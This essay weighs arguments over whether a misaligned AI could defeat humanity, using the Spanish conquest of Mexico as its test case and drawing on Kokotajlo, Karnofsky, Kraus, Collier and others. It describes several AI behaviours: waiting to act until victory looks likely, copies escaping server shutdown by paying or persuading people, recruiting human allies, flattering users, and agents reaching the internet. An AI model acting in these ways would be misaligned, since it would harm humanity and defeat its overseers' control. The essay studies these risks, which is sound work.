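Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew a different lesson from the same war. He argued against the assumption that an AI in a laboratory, with almost no money or physical power, would need godlike technology to defeat everybody else. He pointed to Cortés and two other men who took over large regions without such technology. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured the emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon than he did.

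Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, but not much better, and that they were also cunning in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use all his equipment and then left, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the conquistadors' advantage came from experience. They had heard how earlier conquests went, while the people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar.

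This is a plausible guess, but the thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cunning, since the 500 locals would also have had no ships coming from Spain. Kokotajlo says the conquests succeeded more or less without support from home, but Townsend counts seven ships with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521.

He concludes that an AI takeover might need no new physical technology, because better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and persuasion could be enough. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a would-be ruler starts small, wins a fight, and so gains allies for the next one. That fairly describes how Cortés's 300 men became an army of around 100,000, but it doesn't settle whether an AI could recruit people in the same way.

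Matthew Barnett, who five years later co-wrote the Mechanize essay against the book, objected in the comments that the conquest was mostly due to disease. If most of a country dies and the survivors fall into civil war, he argued, it is misleading to conclude that a small group with a slight military edge can take over a civilisation. He thought it was better to ask whether an AI could create a pandemic, which is how the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book kills people.

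Kokotajlo replied that if a small force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has cut the region's strength by 90 per cent, it has still beaten something 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses far more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Their disagreement depended on this point, which neither had data to settle. Barnett himself later cited a death rate of about 40 per cent for the Aztecs, which makes total collapse harder to assume.

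Kokotajlo first added a caveat to his essay, saying that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct. The first of these, William Prescott's 1843 history of the conquest, persuaded him that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of success without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent. One of his reasons was that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for months before the disease arrived. But that claim comes from Cortés himself, and Townsend thinks he invented it for the king. Kokotajlo's other main reason, that smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies and some of their leaders, is much better. Disease also played no part in Afonso's victories, though Barnett objected that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports.

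Kokotajlo's lesson fits poorly with the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares expect us to lose to technology we didn't know was possible, whereas Kokotajlo's conquerors win mostly with things their enemies could see and soon understood. If he is right, an AI could take over with a much smaller capability gap than superintelligence implies, which is more alarming. But he concludes only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and a single clear case would be enough to show that. "We'd lose" is a claim about nearly every case, so the failed conquests have to count as well.

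### The invasions that failed

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking his cases. He replied that after thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted there would be a third such conqueror, looked for one and found Afonso. This shows that the first two weren't flukes, but not how often such attempts worked, because he was searching for a success. He also wrote that the conquistadors didn't have many failures, whereas Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones and mentions the early attempts on Yucatán and the journey into Amazonia. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around, found little and starved.

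*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay posted on LessWrong in January 2026 and written with extensive help from AI, has the same problem on a larger scale. It pairs thirteen ways that superintelligence could go wrong with historical cases. The takeover cases include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans and the Bolsheviks, and nearly all of them are winners. The essay also calls Cortés's side a "tiny coalition", when it was one of the largest armies in the Americas. The list shows that small groups do sometimes take over, but you can't get odds from it. The political scientist J. C. Sharman similarly criticises histories of European expansion for stringing together Western victories from Cortés to the nineteenth century into a false story, in a passage quoted in *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books.

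Some peoples held out against better-armed invaders for a long time. In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader Lautaro had worked in Valdivia's stables, and the Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. They kept most of their land until the Chilean army took it in the 1880s. The last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan did. In Virginia in the 1570s, Paquiquineo, who had lived among the Spaniards for years, led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans in a new settlement. According to The New York Review of Books, Philip II then cancelled further exploration of that coast.

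All of these peoples eventually lost their independence, which Yudkowsky and Soares could count in their favour, since they consider timing hard to predict. But the Mapuche held out for more than three centuries and used that time to learn, while the Mexica had only about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their city.

Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* (2026) compares the Mexica with the Māori of New Zealand and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. Britain colonised both countries with terrible results, but she judges that the Māori did less badly. They had quickly acquired firearms through trade and built sophisticated fortifications, and they had chiefs the British could negotiate with. Many of those chiefs signed a treaty that preserved some of their rights to land, whereas Britain treated Australia as land belonging to nobody.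 The British also settled New Zealand about 50 years later than Australia, when their treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. She concludes that the weaker side does better if it adopts the stronger side's technology early, stays united, learns all it can about the newcomers and can show them that a war would bring them heavy losses.

She was most struck, though, that she couldn't say what the Mexica should have done, even with centuries of hindsight. Killing Cortés might have given them time, or it might have brought a larger and angrier army. She thinks their chances of staying independent in the long run were very slim whatever they did, mainly because of disease. One commenter replied that allying quickly with the Spaniards looks like a fairly safe choice in hindsight. The Tlaxcalans did so and got exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. The answer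 was that this was harder than it sounds, because the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade, and Cortés was a renegade whose promises might not have bound anyone else.

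## Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the historians by choosing a more one-sided conquest, but an AI would still differ from any invading army in ways that might change who wins. Critics have pointed to several such differences.

### A threat built at home

Spain built its ships and guns an ocean away, where the Aztecs could neither inspect nor stop the work. AI companies, by contrast, train their systems on computers they control, test them before release and can switch them off. Ball complains that the book "skips over the route to such an AI" and doesn't explain why safeguards would inevitably fail. The parable also leaves out this route, because it begins with the ship already in sight.

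Collier makes a more specific complaint about fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks. She says the book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it, although later chapters rely on it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." Collier answers that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people get more than one shot because they can learn from each system before building the next. On her view, the Aztecs would first meet a stranger in a canoe, then a few more in a slightly better boat, and could study each arrival. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it has spent plenty of time in between.

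Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagrees. His side has a decent argument even if progress is gradual, because there must be a first AI capable of defeating humanity, and nobody can safely test what it does with that ability. Transformer quotes the book's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so climbing in small steps doesn't help.

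Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to win. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the first dangerous one should closely resemble one that people have already tested. However, a small increase in ability could cause a large change in behaviour, since an AI would have a reason to behave well until it expected to win a fight. Holden Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, compares this to revolutions, where people mostly avoid attacking the government until they see a real chance of success.

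Watching the AI would help only if people acted on what they saw. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could review a stronger system's memories and emails for signs of malice. He finds it implausible that the company in the book's story does no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. The incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 support both sides, because the agents got onto the internet but people found out.

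Starting inside human society also gives an AI advantages that the Spaniards lacked. Cortés arrived knowing no Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, and had to work through interpreters. An AI trained on human writing has already learned our languages and a great deal about our laws and software, and we are installing it in our offices.

### Inventing a weapon takes more than thought

Europeans had been improving guns for about two centuries before Cortés sailed. To use an unheard-of weapon, an AI would have to invent it, obtain the materials, build it and fix whatever went wrong.

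Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travelling from 120 minutes to 12. The whole trip then takes 72 minutes instead of 180, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share p of a job speeds up by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by:

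1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time spent on a research project, and an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people. The project would then go about ten times faster, because the other 10 per cent would take as long as before.

They reply that a clever mind would work on the other 10 per cent as well. It might find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, or run many rough tests at once. It could also build a device that works whichever of its guesses turns out to be right.

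Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are of mixed quality. The Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, which shows that people can ease a bottleneck, but it still took 13 years. Einstein is a better example. They say that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, and that this delay held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published a figure for how far the sun bends starlight. That figure was half the right one, and he corrected it in 1915 by further theorising, before anyone had a usable measurement. Still, astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, and he was working on a subject with a few simple laws, whereas a living cell is much messier.

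They also point out that engineers can rarely test a space probe in the conditions it will meet, so they put far more thought into getting it right. Kraus notes that the book elsewhere uses space probes as a warning, because their defects often show up only after launch. An AI attacking humanity for the first time would have the same problem, since it couldn't rehearse the whole attack either.

The sharpest disagreement is over molecular machines, which the AI in the book's story invents. These hypothetical devices would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In a long online exchange about their feasibility, a sceptic doubted that even a million superintelligences could develop them in a year with only the Earth's resources, though without claiming that they were impossible. The sceptic argued that building the laboratories could take longer than that, and that the first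 machines would probably disappoint, as new technology tends to. The sceptic added that the machines could help to defeat humanity only if they came before the AI's victory.

A defender replied that the same reasoning in 1600 would have ruled out cars, flying machines and moving pictures. The sceptic answered that anyone in 1600 who called these things "at least 100 years off" would have been right. The defender then argued that progress has sped up. In 1600 the world economy was doubling roughly every 600 years, and now it doubles about every 20, so "at least 100 years" in 1600 is like "at least three years" today.

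The example of 1600 shows that failing to see how to build something is weak evidence that nobody ever will, but it includes only things that people eventually built. Someone in 1600 who couldn't see how to build a perpetual-motion machine was right to doubt it. The conversion from 100 years to three also assumes that invention keeps pace with economic growth, which is a guess.

The defender more carefully suggested spreading your uncertainty over how much extra research the machines might need. You could give a 5 per cent chance to the machines succeeding within the first tenfold increase over all human research to date, then 5 per cent of the remaining probability to the next tenfold increase, and so on. After n increases, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95^n. Five increases, or 100,000 times all human research to date, give about 23 per cent, and ten give about 40 per cent. The 5 per cent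 is only illustrative, and a different figure would change the result a lot. Even so, you can grant a superintelligence an enormous advantage and remain unsure about any particular invention. Yudkowsky and Soares would fairly reply that their argument needs only one of many inventions to work.

### Two findings from 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for computers to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed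 to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

This resembles the parable in one respect, because the reviewers' failure to find the attack turned out to be poor evidence that none existed. But the method was imaginable. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, and the open question was whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Human cryptographers also find unexpected attacks. They broke SIKE, another candidate for a US standard, with an attack that a laptop could run in an hour.

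The HAWK attack is also a computer program, so the researcher could run it and see that it worked without a laboratory. The result is good evidence that AI can find what experts have missed when almost all the work is thinking, but it provides little evidence about inventions that need materials and physical tests.

Even in mathematics, checking a result can take longer than discovering it. The same model took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct.

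Scientists report a similar bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking what AI produces. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Gamble (2026), Codreanu likewise said that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery.

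The growing backlog may mean that scientists are producing hypotheses faster, not that testing has slowed down. The scientists surveyed were also describing their own work from memory, and their answers concern today's AI, which mostly helps people in laboratories that people run. A superintelligence might have better ideas that need fewer tests. Still, the survey is evidence against the assumption that faster thinking leads directly to new technology.

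### Would an AI want to conquer?

Several critics doubt that an AI would have motives like Cortés's desire for gold and status. According to Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and a machine could be intelligent without it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems too and give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems did not evolve as animals did and so need not seek dominance. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry warns against projecting "our own parochial understanding as evolved creatures" onto systems that nobody has invented yet.

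Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed trains it to want things, and that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and nobody in the way. They don't claim that an AI would inherit a lust for conquest. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, protects its queen without any evolved fear of losing it. The critics' objection therefore doesn't refute the book's argument about motives, but it does count against the parable. Every reader already knows what the Spaniards did, so the parable never has to explain why the strangers are dangerous.

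Another reply, made in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), is that an AI unlike us should worry us more because it would be harder to predict and control. This is a good reason to be cautious but not to expect an attack, since an AI we can't predict might have no interest in power.

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against the opposite mistake of expecting a machine to behave mechanically. They quote an old interview in which Kasparov asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel, or conducting the interview in the journalist's place. AI can now do both. But Kasparov's mistake was about what machines could do, so it doesn't tell us much about what they would want.

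Collier points out that today's AI systems learn from human writing, and that when they have acted against people's interests, their motives haven't been very alien. Chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back, which is profitable. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in its "Sydney" persona, flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. This is awkward for both sides, because an AI might pick up something like a conquistador's ambition from what it reads, without any evolution, but it might also pick up a conscience. Collier thinks current training methods deal with behaviour like Sydney's reasonably well, though she agrees that they may not work on much more capable systems.

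### Subjugation is not extinction

The Mexica lost their city and their independence, but they did not die out. More than 1.6 million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl. The Spaniards wanted tribute and labour, which only living people could provide. So even a reader who accepts the whole parable has reason to believe only that "we'd lose", not that "everyone dies". For the second claim, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the chapter before the parable, where they argue that an AI would have no use for us.

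Transformer's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when wiping them out might serve our aims better. A reader replied in the comments that the survival of monkeys "isn't exactly a testament to our restraint", because side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species.

The figures support much of this. Fernández, Kerhoas and colleagues (2021), in *The Current Status of the World's Primates*, found that 319 of 491 primate species, or 65 per cent, were threatened with extinction. Crop farming affected 368 species, hunting 327 and logging 322. Because people often kill primates on purpose, "side effects" isn't quite the right description. Some conservation efforts have succeeded, and the mountain gorilla has recovered enough to leave the most endangered category.

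The same reader pointed to Yudkowsky and Soares's own answer about horses, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* They say the number of horses fell by 80 per cent or more from its peak around 1910, after people invented cars. The horses that remained were still useful, or belonged to people who loved them. A comparable loss of human life would, as they say, be the worst event in history, but it would leave more than a billion people alive.

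To get from there to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the AI would have no use for people and no affection for them. They argue that it could always find a more efficient use for our matter and energy, and that it is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". The last claim matters a great deal because, if the AI had the resources of the solar system, leaving people alone on one planet would mean giving up a relatively small share of them, so a small amount of care could be enough. We can't infer how much an AI would care from the conquest of Mexico or the decline of the horse.

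### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky's case in Cold Takes avoids several of these difficulties, because his AIs are no cleverer than people and don't need any unknown technology. He notes that training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

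He bases this estimate on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, and assumes that such a system arrives around 2036. Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies, until there were billions. The starting number depends on a forecast of costs, and if the AI were more expensive to run, there would be far fewer copies at first.

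People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to find somewhere safe to run. They might pay, threaten or persuade people to rent property for them, much as Cortés recruited towns around the lake. He compares the AIs to an enormous population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He says we would be right to worry about those humans even though they couldn't touch anything here.

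A more serious objection is that AIs belonging to different companies and governments might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and coordinate against humanity. He assumes they do so that he can ask who would win. Kraus thinks this assumption may be wrong, because AI systems might be easier to align than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and even imperfect alignment could prevent widespread collusion.

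Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so his argument doesn't show that humanity would go extinct either. But it doesn't depend on the Aztec analogy, because humans could recognise every method the AIs used and still lose because they were outnumbered. That is closer to what happened in 1521, when the Mexica had learned how Spanish weapons worked but lost to a besieging army of roughly 100,000.
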